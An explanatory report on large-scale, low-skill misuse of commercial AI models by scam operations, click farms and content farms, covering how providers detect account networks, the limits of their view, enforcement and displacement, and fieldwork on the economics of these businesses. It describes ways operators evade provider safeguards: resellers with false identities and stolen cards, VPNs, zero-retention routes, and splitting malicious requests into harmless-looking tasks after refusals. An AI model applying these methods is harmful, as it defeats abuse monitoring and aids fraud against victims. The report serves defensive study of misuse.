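# Detecting and deterring large-scale, low-skill misuse of commercial AI models

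## What low-skill scaled misuse is and what an AI provider can see of it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, programs that write, translate and hold conversations on request. Most customers use the models for ordinary work, but some run businesses that need large amounts of deceptive text, which the models can write and translate cheaply. Low-skill scaled misuse is the harmful or deceptive use of an AI model where the damage comes from volume and organisation, with little need for expert knowledge. A typical case is a romance scam with shift supervisors and a translation desk, where nobody has to know how to program and no single message is hard to write.

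*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a taxonomy of early cases, cites chat interfaces that "require minimal technical knowledge" as one reason generative AI tools spread so widely. It also uses the term "sockpuppeting" for a tactic that recurs throughout low-skill misuse, in which someone invents a person with AI and has that person act in the world.

Low-skill scaled misuse is a different problem from expert misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains examples of both. A cell in northern Yemen used the company's model, Claude, to develop guidance software for rockets, and a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on the adaptation of bird flu to mammals. In a low-skill case from the same period, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played three of every four people a user could meet. The danger in the weapons and virus cases depends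 on how much skilled work the model can do, and a provider (a company that sells or gives access to a model running on its own servers) can block some of those requests based on their subject alone. It can't block a good-morning message to a lonely stranger that way, because the message itself contains nothing objectionable.

The boundary has become less clear in hacking. Anthropic's investigators found that lone operators now sustain campaigns that recently needed a skilled team. An unskilled hacker using a capable model still falls outside the definition of low-skill scaled misuse, because the damage comes from expertise, even if the model supplies it.

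### The businesses and their products

A click farm is a business that produces or resells fake likes, followers, views or accounts in bulk. Its customers want to look more popular than they are. Click farms used to sell mostly clicks, but language models let them sell comments and personal profiles too.

A content farm publishes material in bulk to earn advertising or platform payments. Each page earns little, so the business is profitable only if each page costs almost nothing to make. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for a group of accounts that wrote posts for Rybar, a Russian-origin propaganda network.

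The goods that these businesses and their criminal cousins now make with AI models include:

- search spam, meaning pages and keyword lists whose only purpose is to rank in search engines;
- fabricated news, and articles that hide who commissioned them, such as the Spanish-language pieces that a probable Chinese operator placed in Latin American newspapers, a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025);
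- scam scripts, which OpenAI's investigators divide into a "ping" (the cold contact), a "zing" (the stirring of emotion) and a "sting" (the extraction of money);
- false profiles, complete with a job, a home town, hobbies and sometimes forged credentials;
- bulk comments, which the operators in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) ordered in fixed quantities, short and colloquial.

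Scammers often use AI models less for composing messages to victims than for other tasks. Those OpenAI described in 2025 used its models more often to translate ongoing chats, turning their own Chinese messages into the victim's language and the replies into Chinese. A later group had the model write daily reports on its victims and translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. KERO's *Evolution, not revolution* quotes Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, describing the general pattern as "new tools to do the same old job."

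### Five routes to a model

Most people reach a model through a chat website or app, with a free account or a paid subscription, and the provider keeps a detailed record of them. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects a customer's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, and stores the prompts and files they submit. It also receives the IP address (the network address from which a request comes), the time of each request, the time zone and device identifiers from the customer's browser and device. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists much the same, plus a phone number at sign-up and the customer's internet provider. A free account leaves no payment record, so the provider has one less piece of information for linking it to other accounts.

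Customers control much of this information and can give false names. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI banned in 2026 hid their location with VPNs, which replace a user's network address with another. Since July 2026, Anthropic may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity in certain circumstances, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*, but the change does not cover its developer platform or enterprise accounts.

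The third route is the developer platform, where a customer's own software sends requests to the model automatically through a programming interface, or API. A single API account may therefore serve one programmer or an app with a hundred thousand users whom the provider does not know. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results from automated classifiers. Customers approved for "zero data retention" can keep their content out of the logs, but they become responsible for making their own users follow OpenAI's rules. One romance scam used two routes at once. Its staff typed into chat accounts, while an API customer ran a chatbot that greeted new victims as a flirtatious receptionist.

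Businesses can also rent models through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry, which divides the record of their use between the platform and the model's maker. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, promised in the April 2026 text of *Data protection* that model makers had no access to logs, prompts or responses. It ran its own automated checks for recurring misuse and, under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, shared at most anonymised metrics with model makers. A model maker might therefore learn that someone was using its model to produce spam, but not who it was.

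That separation has since weakened. A newer edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows AWS to store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances, with exceptions for particular models. Security analysts at Securosis write that Amazon has abandoned its guarantee that model makers never see customer data. Microsoft analyses prompts and responses on its platform for patterns of misuse, though some customers may apply to modify the monitoring.

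The last route is through a reseller, which opens or buys many accounts with a provider and sells access through them. Anthropic describes proxy services, known as "transfer stations", that create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. The provider still receives the text of every request, but the registration, payment and network address belong to the reseller. Anthropic traced one account to a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The dating-app studio also bought its access from resellers.

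### Where the provider's view ends

A provider can see a scammer draft a message but usually can't see whether it is sent. OpenAI places AI companies in the middle of a chain, between "upstream" firms such as email and hosting services and the "downstream" websites and social networks where the text appears. The people who read the text and the banks that move their money are further down the chain.

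This gap makes harm hard for a provider to estimate. In OpenAI's 2025 account of a Cambodian romance scam, the conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars, but the company could not tell whether anyone had made them. A year later, it had the same problem with the scam that ran the automated receptionist. The figures it had, hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI could not verify the sums, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses.

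The amount of text generated also isn't a reliable measure of the damage it does. OpenAI found that some social media posts from a single AI-written batch drew tens of thousands of views, while others drew almost none. Its investigators attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them, which a social network can measure but an AI company cannot.

Operators sometimes fill the gap through carelessness, by pasting in receipts, staff reports and victims' replies. One user who wanted tax advice gave his occupation as "scammer". The provider also sees things that no social network can, such as unsent drafts and a single customer writing for two campaigns that look unrelated from outside. Combining what the provider and the social network see gives the fullest picture. After OpenAI shared its findings about the Cambodian accounts, Meta, which owns Facebook and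 Instagram, connected the activity to a newly established scam compound.

### Why a single request looks harmless

At a hypothetical firm with thirty employees and sixty chat accounts, some employees run a romance scam and others sell product reviews. For the scam, one employee asks the model to translate "Good morning, did you sleep well?" into Indonesian. Another asks for ten short, casual comments about a rice cooker, no two alike, to use for the reviews. Language students and shopkeepers send the same requests every day, and a model that refused them would be of little use.

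Suppose that one account in a thousand belongs to a firm like this, and that such accounts ask for batches of product comments ten times as often as other accounts do. A provider that banned everyone who made the request would still ban about a hundred legitimate customers for each account it was looking for. Legitimate customers who are wrongly flagged or banned are called false positives.

The sixty accounts all fall silent during the same lunch hour. Forty of them have translated the same greeting, each time with a different man's name in it, and all the subscriptions are charged to four bank cards. Each of these facts is a signal, meaning an observation about an account, a payment or a pattern of use that changes the probability of misuse. Accounts at a language school might share a card, but the changing names would be harder to explain. Together, the facts suggest an account network,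 a set of accounts that look separate but have one operator.

Anthropic's researchers built Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations so that staff can look for patterns without reading everything. *Clio* (2024) describes a real case of this kind, a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating, and removed them. The researchers caution that such a tool cannot determine what a user intends or observe what happens outside the conversation, so a person has to investigate before the company acts.

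API traffic can reveal just as little. The dating-app studio gave Claude standing instructions that read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic's investigators concluded that the deception and the charging of users were "not visible from inside any exchange".

Skilled offenders have to work to make their requests look harmless. An Iranian group that Anthropic banned split its malware projects into innocent-looking web-development tasks because Claude refused nine in ten of its openly malicious requests. A scam office doesn't need to do this because its work already consists of small, ordinary tasks.

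Finding the pattern requires a record of earlier requests, which conflicts with customers' privacy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that harmful intent often becomes clear only across several interactions, and that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction alone. OpenAI is introducing a system that looks for patterns automatically and sends the company a warning without the text of the interactions. Anthropic instead requires 30 days of retention from business customers who use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

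Both companies were mainly concerned with sophisticated attacks. Anthropic's rule would not have applied to the dating network, which used less capable models. A scam office would also struggle to get approval for zero retention in its own name, but it might get it through an intermediary. One reseller platform in Anthropic's biology cases used zero retention to hide its customers' requests.

### Deterrence and displacement

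Once a provider has recognised the firm with the sixty accounts, it can refuse its requests, slow them down, demand identification, ban the accounts or sue. These are all forms of enforcement, and their value depends on what the firm does next. Deterrence means that misuse does not happen because its expected cost exceeds its expected return. The review room might close, for example, if replacement accounts cost more than the reviews bring in. Displacement means that misuse moves to another account, provider, model or method after enforcement.

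Moving to a new account can be quick. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology reseller in May 2026, and the operator had access again within days.

A firm can also leave commercial providers by using an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, so there is no account to ban. When Anthropic cut off a consultant who had used Claude to build a telephone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, it ended his design work but had no control over the system itself, which ran on local models.

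Hosted open-weight services fall between these two. They are companies that run open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware or the skill. Such a company can see its customers' accounts and ban them, so a firm that moves to one is still supervised, though how closely depends on the company.

Offenders may not switch to alternatives just because they exist. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that Chinese influence operators were still using its models, for reasons it could not explain, even though an official strategy it had uncovered favoured locally run Chinese ones.

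Enforcement can both reduce the total harm and move some of it elsewhere. A firm that comes back after two weeks with half its accounts and a worse model does less damage than before, while one that comes back the next morning at full strength does not. The number of banned accounts is the same in both cases, and the provider may never learn which of these happened, because the work now runs under another name or on someone else's servers.

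## Fieldwork inside click farms: who runs them, how they are organised and what they pay

An AI provider knows a click farm only through its accounts, payments and requests. A few researchers and at least one journalist have met click farm owners and workers in person. Most did so before language models were widely sold, so they describe the business as it was then and report little about how click farms use AI today.

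### A follower business near Jakarta

*Illicit Economies of the Internet*, by the anthropologist Johan Lindquist (2018), draws on interviews with several dozen people in the follower trade, nearly all of them in Indonesia. Lindquist found sellers by searching for phrases such as "jual follower" (sell follower). Most were men in their late teens and twenties who were in college or had recently dropped out. They had taught themselves the business from YouTube tutorials, Google Translate and internet forums, and many had started as teenagers by selling accounts for online games.

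One of the older sellers, whom Lindquist calls Herman, works from his house in Tangerang, on the western side of greater Jakarta. He began selling Twitter followers around 2012 and later moved to Instagram. He runs the business on second-hand computers, a server in Singapore and a rotating proxy service, which keeps changing the network address his traffic seems to come from. He rents the main software from a programmer because he can't write it himself.

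Herman is mainly a wholesaler. About 800 small traders who resell followers have registered on his website, and around half are active. A reseller logs in, chooses from a menu of followers at different prices, pays from a prepaid balance and enters the customer's Instagram name. The followers arrive gradually. Resellers often charge at least double what they paid, and many work on the side from a phone.

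He sells two kinds of follower. "Aktif" followers are real Indonesian accounts whose owners have handed over their passwords, usually in exchange for free followers. The owners may change the password or unfollow the customer at any time. "Pasif" followers are accounts that software creates and operates. The cheapest have no photos or posts, which makes them easy for Instagram to spot.

Herman buys the pasif kind from foreign wholesale websites known as SMM ("social media marketing") panels, such as Just Another Panel. He connected his site to the panel's through an API, which took no programming skill, and orders now pass through automatically. He doesn't know who makes the accounts. Indonesian sellers guess that the panels are resellers too, and that the accounts are made in countries with more programmers, perhaps India, Russia or Turkey. The panel was still seeking resellers in July 2026,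 when Cyprus Mail's promotional list *7 best smm panel for youtube instagram tiktok 2026* (2026) included it.

Herman's turnover is around 15,000 US dollars a month. Eight people, mostly friends, neighbours and relatives, work for him in shifts around the clock. One group answers questions from resellers and other buyers on WhatsApp, while another makes price lists and tries to get the firm's posts to the top of hashtag searches. If more than half of an order's followers disappear within 30 days, Herman replaces them for free. With bonuses, his staff earn more than the legal minimum of about 250 dollars a month. Eight minimum wages would come to about 2,000 dollars, or 13% of turnover, but Lindquist doesn't give Herman's other costs, so his profit is unknown.

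The eight employees write to customers and advertise, and a language model could do much of both. They do almost no clicking. If a business like Herman's became an AI provider's customer, the provider would probably see sales chat and advertising copy more often than anything resembling a fake follower.

### Automation and the people it still needs

Lindquist later studied the wider market with the media researcher Esther Weltevrede, combining ethnography with digital methods. *The platformization of the follower factory* (Lindquist and Weltevrede, 2024) found a shift from manual clicking to automation. Automation allowed resellers to grow, and the larger ones then needed people for marketing and customer service. As a result, small household firms spread across poorer countries, all connected to the same automated supply.

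The pair had earlier interviewed suppliers in Indonesia, Morocco and Turkey for the 2021 SSRC essay *Negotiating Authenticity in the Market for Fake Followers on Social Media*. The Moroccan supplier used to deliver 200,000 followers in a day. Then an Instagram security update blocked his proxies and started detecting automated activity, and he had to find out by trial and error how fast he could add followers. The Turkish supplier said an account without photos and posts was worthless. He had made his accounts send each other direct messages so they would look used.

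Lindquist and Weltevrede also bought Instagram followers. Sellers advertised different grades, such as "super VIP real", but the followers behaved much alike and lasted about the same length of time. The researchers concluded that suppliers change their methods after an update and quickly settle into new ones. *Authenticity Governance and the Market for Social Media Engagements* (2024) describes this as a continuing negotiation between the market and the social networks' rules.

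In 2015, the journalist Doug Clark reported in The New Republic that most click farms were already small teams running software. The manual work he saw came one step earlier, in making the accounts. Near Cebu City in the Philippines, a man using the name Richard Braggs employed 17 people in round-the-clock shifts to create Facebook accounts and sell them to click farms. One of his workers, aged 17, took a false identity from a name-generating website, opened an email address and added a photo that colleagues had copied from a dating site. To prove that the account had a phone number, she then put a SIM card into an old Nokia phone and entered the code that Facebook texted to it, a step called SMS verification.

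Each account took her about three minutes to make, and she made more than 100 a day. Braggs paid her about 215 dollars a month and sold the accounts for at least 70 cents each, so about three days of her output covered her monthly pay, before SIM cards and other expenses. A language model could now invent the identity and write the profile, but someone would still have to supply the phone number.

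### Working for cents in Brazil

People still click by hand in Brazil, where click farms are online platforms that give small tasks to people at home. Grohmann, Aquino and colleagues studied these platforms between October 2020 and January 2022 (*Plataformas de fazendas de cliques*, 2022). They observed four platforms, followed workers' WhatsApp and Facebook groups, watched the YouTube channels that recruit newcomers, and interviewed workers. Many of the workers were women, and the typical worker had a history of informal jobs. Some had lost work in the pandemic. Others had started on a borrowed phone and bought their first one with their earnings.

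The platforms sell "real followers" to clients and pay workers for each follow, like or comment. In March 2021, one platform cut its rate from 1 centavo (a hundredth of a real) to 0.6 of a centavo, or about an eighth of a US cent. At that rate, a worker needs 167 actions to earn one real. The platform also suggests a pace of about 30 actions an hour to avoid Instagram's blocks. If that limit applies to each account, an account can earn at most 18 centavos an hour.

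Workers therefore operate many accounts, in some cases 200 at once. At the suggested pace, running 200 accounts would take 6,000 actions an hour, more than one every second, which nobody can do by hand. Many workers buy bots, some of which manage up to 300 accounts. One interviewee said that people who only worked manually no longer made money. Because workers can't live on the rate, clients who pay extra for human followers get automated ones.

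The platforms officially forbid fake accounts but explain how to make convincing ones. A profile needs a Brazilian name, a biography, photos of a real person, at least 60 followers and at least four posts. One platform recommends opening new accounts in a private browser window over a mobile connection, and restarting the phone before each further account. *Platform scams*, which compares several kinds of platform work, treats these click farms as a case of platforms leading workers to deceive third parties.

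Workers also sell each other ready-made accounts in WhatsApp groups, usually for about one Brazilian real each, along with bots, tutorials and packs of photos, mostly of women. Some workers used an AI website to generate faces of people who do not exist. *Click farm platforms* (2022), a related study that also covers Colombia, describes this trade as a new version of the region's old resale markets. The Brazilian platforms eventually began selling their own bots.

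Workers can also disrupt the business. After the rate cut in March 2021, they organised what Grohmann's team calls the first strike at Brazilian click farms. Some proposed unfollowing every client, so that buyers would notice the losses and complain.

### Advertising professionals in Manila

In the Philippines, the people selling fake support for politicians often had respectable careers. For *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, Ong and Cabañes (2018) interviewed 20 of them between December 2016 and December 2017. The researchers began with personal contacts in the advertising industry, who introduced them to lower-level staff. They also watched more than 20 political pages, groups and accounts. Some interviewees shared the passwords to their fake accounts, so the researchers could compare what people said in the interviews with what they had posted.

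Six of the 20 were strategists with day jobs at advertising and public relations firms. A strategist agrees the aims with the politician, writes the campaign plan and hires everyone else. Another five ran anonymous pages of jokes or inspirational quotes, with 50,000 to 2 million followers, and slipped paid political messages among the usual posts. The other nine operated fake accounts. They posted prepared text on a fixed schedule and had to produce a set number of posts or comments each day, partly to make the larger pages look popular.

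Pay depended on rank. Strategists paid page owners according to the likes and shares they attracted, and offered prizes such as a new iPhone. Freelance account operators earned a daily fee for meeting their quota, while junior employees in politicians' offices often got nothing beyond their salary. One page owner who managed others said that genuine fans of a candidate wrote 30 to 50 posts a day, while people who were only in it for the fee wrote about five.

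The strategists distrusted bots because automated accounts were easy to spot and didn't inspire people. They preferred writers who knew the jokes and slang of ordinary Filipinos. This was reasonable in 2017, but language models can now write colloquially, and OpenAI has since banned accounts linked to a Philippine marketing company. A chapter in *Digital Hate* also focuses on the advertising link, tracing the country's "troll armies" mainly to political consultancies in its creative industries.

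### How well the sweatshop picture holds up

Herman's employees earn more than the minimum wage, most of them also sell followers themselves, and they often leave to start their own businesses. His firm doesn't resemble the digital sweatshops that newspapers and some scholars have described, where rows of badly paid workers click all day under close supervision. Lindquist compares the arrangement at Herman's firm to patronage, in which the boss keeps most of the profit but depends on his workers' trust. Clark thought Braggs's account farm felt more like a startup, with a cook, an office puppy and extra pay for night shifts.

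Ong and Cabañes set out to find outsourced political sweatshops and reported no evidence of them. However, they had not yet formally interviewed the operators in call-centre-style offices, some of them in the provinces, and a sweatshop would most likely be in one of those offices. Similarly, Lindquist knew the sellers, but his interviews did not cover the production of pasif followers, which took place abroad and was outside Herman's own knowledge.

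The Brazilian evidence is the strongest reason to keep part of the sweatshop comparison. These workers were not in a sweatshop building under a supervisor, but their hours and pay were close to what the comparison suggests. Some women spent about 12 hours a day on click work, including the time needed to create profiles and run bots. If Instagram blocked an account, the click-work platform didn't pay for that account's tasks, and one worker had lost more than 200 reais this way. Yet many workers were grateful for the income. One posted a photo of her full refrigerator and thanked God and the platform.

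The difference affects what a ban can achieve. Herman's employees learn the trade on the job and can set up on their own with little money, so closing his firm would leave eight people who know how to replace it. A Brazilian worker has less to invest but a strong reason to try any tool that raises output. Neither group resembles the captive workforce suggested by the word "sweatshop". The fieldwork doesn't cover romance-scam compounds, so these findings may not apply to them.

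### Where the sellers and buyers are

Earlier research placed most click farms in Asia and most of their buyers in North America and Europe. Lindquist's Stockholm University project, *Shadow Economies of the Internet*, set out to test that division. Many of the Indonesian sellers he met served only Indonesians, mainly because their English was weak. In Brazil, almost every client that Grohmann's team identified was Brazilian. Most were influencers, including many fitness trainers, and only a few were politicians or footballers. The strategists in Manila worked for local politicians. Braggs, the exception, had orders for Brazilian gym enthusiasts and gay men in San Francisco, and a large one from Chinese hackers.

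Each country had conditions that suited click farming. Indonesia had heavy social media use and many young people with digital skills but few good jobs. In Brazil, informal work was already normal, and Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli counted more than 50 platforms for small online tasks (*Microwork in Brazil*, 2024). The Philippines had English-speaking call-centre workers, a large freelance workforce and politicians who compete on personality more than party.

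These three countries are also where the researchers had contacts or previous experience, so the studies can't show that click farms are more common there than elsewhere. An AI provider that treated an Indonesian or Brazilian address as suspicious would mostly flag ordinary customers. A change in the languages an account uses might be a better signal. Several of Lindquist's sellers wanted to reach foreign buyers, and machine translation has removed much of the language barrier. If such firms now use AI models to expand, their accounts should start to include sales conversations in languages that the staff don't speak.

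### What such businesses might look like to an AI provider

None of these researchers examined accounts with an AI company, so the traces in the table are inferences from how the businesses worked. The evidence is also limited. Ong and Cabañes interviewed 20 people, and the Brazilian researchers say their sample of clients was not statistically representative. Everyone had agreed to talk, which probably left out the most criminal operators, and Herman, who did talk, still had some suspicion that Lindquist was a spy for Instagram.

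| What the fieldwork found | What an AI provider might see | Who else might look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working in shifts around the clock | Accounts that are active day and night, with changes of style at fixed hours | Call centres and other firms with night staff |
| Profiles that must meet a fixed specification | Hundreds of short biographies with the same structure and different names | Game studios, or programmers who need test data |
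| Hundreds of small traders behind one supplier | One account writing for many unrelated customers, or many accounts using the same price list | Marketing agencies and franchises |
| Prepared scripts and daily quotas | One message reworded in many voices, in round-number batches | Advertisers testing different versions |
| A market that stops when Instagram changes its security | Apparently unrelated accounts falling silent on the same day | Users of legitimate Instagram tools |

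The sudden stops are the most unusual of these traces. According to Lindquist, the whole international market halts temporarily during Instagram's security updates, until programmers have repaired the software. A firm that used an AI model to write comments for automatic delivery would have no reason to generate more during that time. But its customer service staff would have angry resellers to answer, and the accounts they used to do so might become busier. Once the software was running again, free replacements for lost followers could bring a burst of requests for new profiles. A provider that looked only for a drop in use would miss these increases. It would also need the dates of the updates, which Instagram's owner, Meta, knows best.

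The chain of small traders could look very different to an AI provider depending on who holds the accounts. If Herman offered AI-written comments through his website, one API account might handle orders from all 400 active resellers, and the provider would see requests about a mayor, a gym and a brand of shampoo within the same minute. If each reseller used a separate chat subscription instead, there would be hundreds of small accounts with different owners and bank cards, and banning one would barely affect Herman's sales. These would not be an account network in the strict sense, since no single person runs them, and a shared template might be the only visible link.

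The Manila strategists would be the hardest to recognise. They worked for household brands as well as politicians, using the same vocabulary and kind of campaign plan for both. A request for key messages, hashtags and a posting schedule is ordinary agency work. The deception begins when someone assigns the messages to invented people. Workers lower in the hierarchy did this, and they might have used separate AI accounts or no AI at all. Some switched between male and female voices for different personas. A provider might notice one political message rewritten for a dozen such voices, but a novelist or an honest campaign testing its slogans could ask for something similar.

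## Tracking AI content farms from the outside: output, income and location

Content farms need readers, so they publish their work openly, whereas click farms sell followers and accounts to customers who hope nobody will examine them closely. Researchers can count and collect a content farm's posts, compare their wording and record which advertisements appear beside the articles, all without contacting the operators.

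*Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) tracks a network of 340 Facebook pages run mainly from Vietnam. The pages posted AI-written stories about politics, celebrities and sport for readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and sent those readers to websites that earned money from advertising. Since 2025 the network had published 355,296 posts, or about 1,000 per page. On its busiest day, 4 May 2026, it published 3,919, or 11 to 12 per page. One person could write that much for one page, but writing it for all 340 would take a large newsroom or a language model.

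The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, an average of about 267 per post. A few popular posts could account for most of that total, and some of the reactions may have come from fake accounts.

The researchers also checked 5,894 posts from the pages that covered Canadian news and found 54% of them false or unsupported. A typical post took a real topic and added an invented quotation, statistic or dramatic scene. The checked posts were less than 2% of the network's output, so the share could be quite different on pages about celebrities or sport.

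### How the researchers connected the pages

Three patterns linked the pages. Someone had created and renamed them in batches. The same invented stories appeared across the network. The operators reused one template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. For example, a story in which a conservative senator secretly pays a widow's rent could run again with a liberal senator's name.

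The renaming is probably the strongest evidence, because only someone who controls a page can change its name. Shared stories are weaker evidence, since spammers copy each other and buy the same guides. But a template used to flatter both parties suggests that the operators wanted clicks more than a win for either side.

Researchers used similar methods before language models were common. For Hao's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021), the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen wrote a program to group pages that posted in coordination and in languages mainly used outside the operators' countries. It found more than 2,000 such pages in Cambodia and Vietnam. Facebook called the analysis flawed and said many of the pages had never earned money on its platform. AI may have made such searches harder, because a model can reword a story for every page that carries it.

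### Twenty-five people in Hanoi

In November 2026, an investigation by Dutch and Belgian journalists for the Dutch public broadcaster KRO-NCRV found 756 Dutch-language Facebook pages that people in Vietnam secretly managed (Vermanen, Druijf and colleagues, *Vietnamese nepnieuwsfabrieken verklaren 70 BN’ers onterecht dood op Facebook*). The pages had published at least 931,000 posts in two years. Some posts falsely announced the deaths of celebrities, including at least 70 Dutch ones, among them the king. The journalists traced at least half of the pages to BeeUp, a company in Hanoi.

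BeeUp's chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, said about 25 people worked there and nobody checked the posts. Each employee wrote for three or four countries, mostly in Europe, because he considered those countries fairly easy to exploit and others brought in too little money.

If BeeUp's pages, which were half of the total, also accounted for half of the posts, the company published about 640 Dutch-language posts a day. That is roughly 25 per employee, on top of their work for other countries. To an AI provider, this might look like 25 office workers who each ask for a few dozen short articles and translations a day. A busy marketing agency could easily generate as much text.

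BeeUp also used fake followers to make its pages look credible. The 756 pages had 8.7 million followers, and a sample suggested that a large share were fake. Content farms can therefore be customers of click farms, and their follower counts are a poor guide to how many people they reach.

The business is older than the AI models it now uses. Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site that contributed to the investigation, was already writing about Vietnamese spam networks in 2021, according to its report *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026). The site attributes the current volume of spam to AI.

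### Counting websites

Facebook pages are only part of the business, since many farms earn their money on their own websites. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had counted 3,006 AI content-farm websites by March 2026. It works with Pangram Labs, which sells software for recognising AI-written text. The software flags sites where AI appears to have produced a substantial part of the content, and NewsGuard's analysts review them and remove false positives. NewsGuard counts a site only if it also fails to disclose its use of AI clearly and is presented so that an ordinary reader would assume people wrote it.

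NewsGuard reported that the number of sites had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. That rate must be recent, because even a count that started the year at zero would have reached 3,006 with about 250 new sites a month. Either farms were opening faster than before or the new software was finding them faster, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Comparisons over a longer period are even less certain. NewsGuard's first count in 2023 was 49 sites, which rose to 125 within weeks, according to MediaPost's *AI-Generated News Sites More Than Double*. The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* describes a later count, which included only sites that published AI content without adequate human oversight. The 2026 criteria don't include that condition, so some of the growth since then may come from the broader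 definition.

The total also includes sites that aren't businesses, such as the 358 (12% of the total) that NewsGuard linked to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers. Both companies sell detection services and benefit if advertisers worry about content farms. The count is still useful, but it would be more so with an independent estimate of how many sites the software misses.

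### How the money reaches a farm

Most of the websites earn money through automated advertising. A site's owner signs up with an advertising system such as Google's AdSense. When someone opens an article, the system offers space on the page to advertisers, whose software bids to show that reader an advertisement. The winner's advertisement appears, and the site receives part of the payment. An advertiser may ask to reach adults in Ontario, for example, without choosing or even seeing the sites where its advertisement appears.

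Canadian companies and public bodies unknowingly funded the Vietnamese network this way. NewsGuard gives a similar example from October 2025, when a content farm falsely claimed that Coca-Cola, which wasn't a Super Bowl sponsor, had threatened to stop sponsoring the event. The story carried advertisements for AT&T, Expedia and several other well-known brands.

Social networks also pay some creators directly. In 2024, 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* investigated creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who made AI images for Facebook's bonus scheme. They learned from YouTube videos and guides sold on Telegram. It reported that some made pictures manually on their phones with Microsoft's standalone image tool, while larger operations used software to post automatically. The reporter tried the methods and flooded Facebook with such images himself.

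A later article, 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle*, blames the flood of divisive AI content almost entirely on social networks' payment schemes. That may go too far, since farms that rely on Google's advertising can earn money without those payments. Both kinds of income come from companies other than the AI provider. A provider can make articles slower or more expensive to produce by banning accounts, but Google, Meta and the advertisers decide whether an article earns anything. Their control is incomplete. Euronews' *Banned but still paid* reported in June 2026 that some banned disinformation accounts continued to make money on Facebook.

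### What a thousand views is worth

A page's monthly income is its monthly views, in thousands, times the payment per thousand views. If the payment is two dollars, a page with 125,000 views a month earns 250 dollars, about the legal minimum wage for Herman's employees near Jakarta when Lindquist studied them. Someone in the United States who wanted to replace a monthly salary of 4,000 dollars would need two million views a month.

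Advertisers pay more to reach people in rich countries, so a content farm profits most when its audience is in a rich country and its staff are poorly paid. Gyan Abhishek, an Indian YouTube influencer quoted by 404 Media, told his viewers that American traffic would earn them more even with fewer views. He also said that Facebook paid 100 dollars per 1,000 likes. At that rate, 2,500 likes would earn 250 dollars.

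Abhishek's figures may be unreliable. He estimated that a picture with 700 likes had earned $100, but at his own rate it would have earned $70. Influencers like him also attract an audience by making the work sound profitable. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* gives a much wider range, from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per post.

With such uneven returns, operators do best by posting as much as they can. If 99 posts earn two cents each and the hundredth earns 200 dollars, the average is about two dollars. A writer paid 250 dollars a month who finishes five articles every working day costs about 2.27 dollars per article, so the farm loses money. If a language model raises the writer's output to 25 articles a day, the cost per article falls to about 45 cents, before paying for the model and the website, and the farm becomes profitable even though no single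 article is more popular.

Reported earnings suggest that publishers can make far more than local wages. Hao found in 2021 that clickbait publishers in Myanmar could make thousands of dollars a month, ten times the average salary. Facebook paid them directly through Instant Articles, which placed advertisements in articles and gave Facebook up to 30% of the revenue. Meta disputed Hao's main findings.

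But low wages can't be the whole explanation, because the business is also profitable in a rich country when the audience is large enough. Vermanen and Thomas reported in *Hoe ruim 50 dubieuze Nederlandse Youtube-kanalen tonnen verdienen met AI-video's* that more than 50 Dutch YouTube channels were making hundreds of thousands of euros from AI videos.

Money also explains much of the political content. De Kanttekening's *Vietnamese bedrijven overspoelen Facebook met radicaal-rechts nepnieuws over Nederland* (2026) describes more than 40,000 misleading posts about Dutch politics, many of which praised right-wing politicians and attacked migrants. The makers cared more about advertising income than ideology. The Star's *AI 'slopaganda' polluting Canada separatism conversation* (2026) quotes a Canadian researcher on 20 YouTube channels about Alberta's possible secession, which had received more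 than 40 million views in a year. He likewise called polarising subjects lucrative. A provider that found the scripts for such videos in a customer's account could easily mistake an advertising business for a political campaign.

### Finding out where a farm is

Facebook shows administrators' countries for only some pages. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) examined at least 500 pages that posed as American news outlets and sent readers to 39 websites. Facebook disclosed locations for 119 of the pages, and 56 of those had at least one administrator in Cambodia. Only eight websites had a public record of the registrant's location, and all eight listed the Cambodian province of Siem Reap. Many usernames on the websites were also typical of Khmer speakers. Together, these details are good evidence that people in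 Cambodia were involved in the network, but weak evidence about any single page without a disclosed location.

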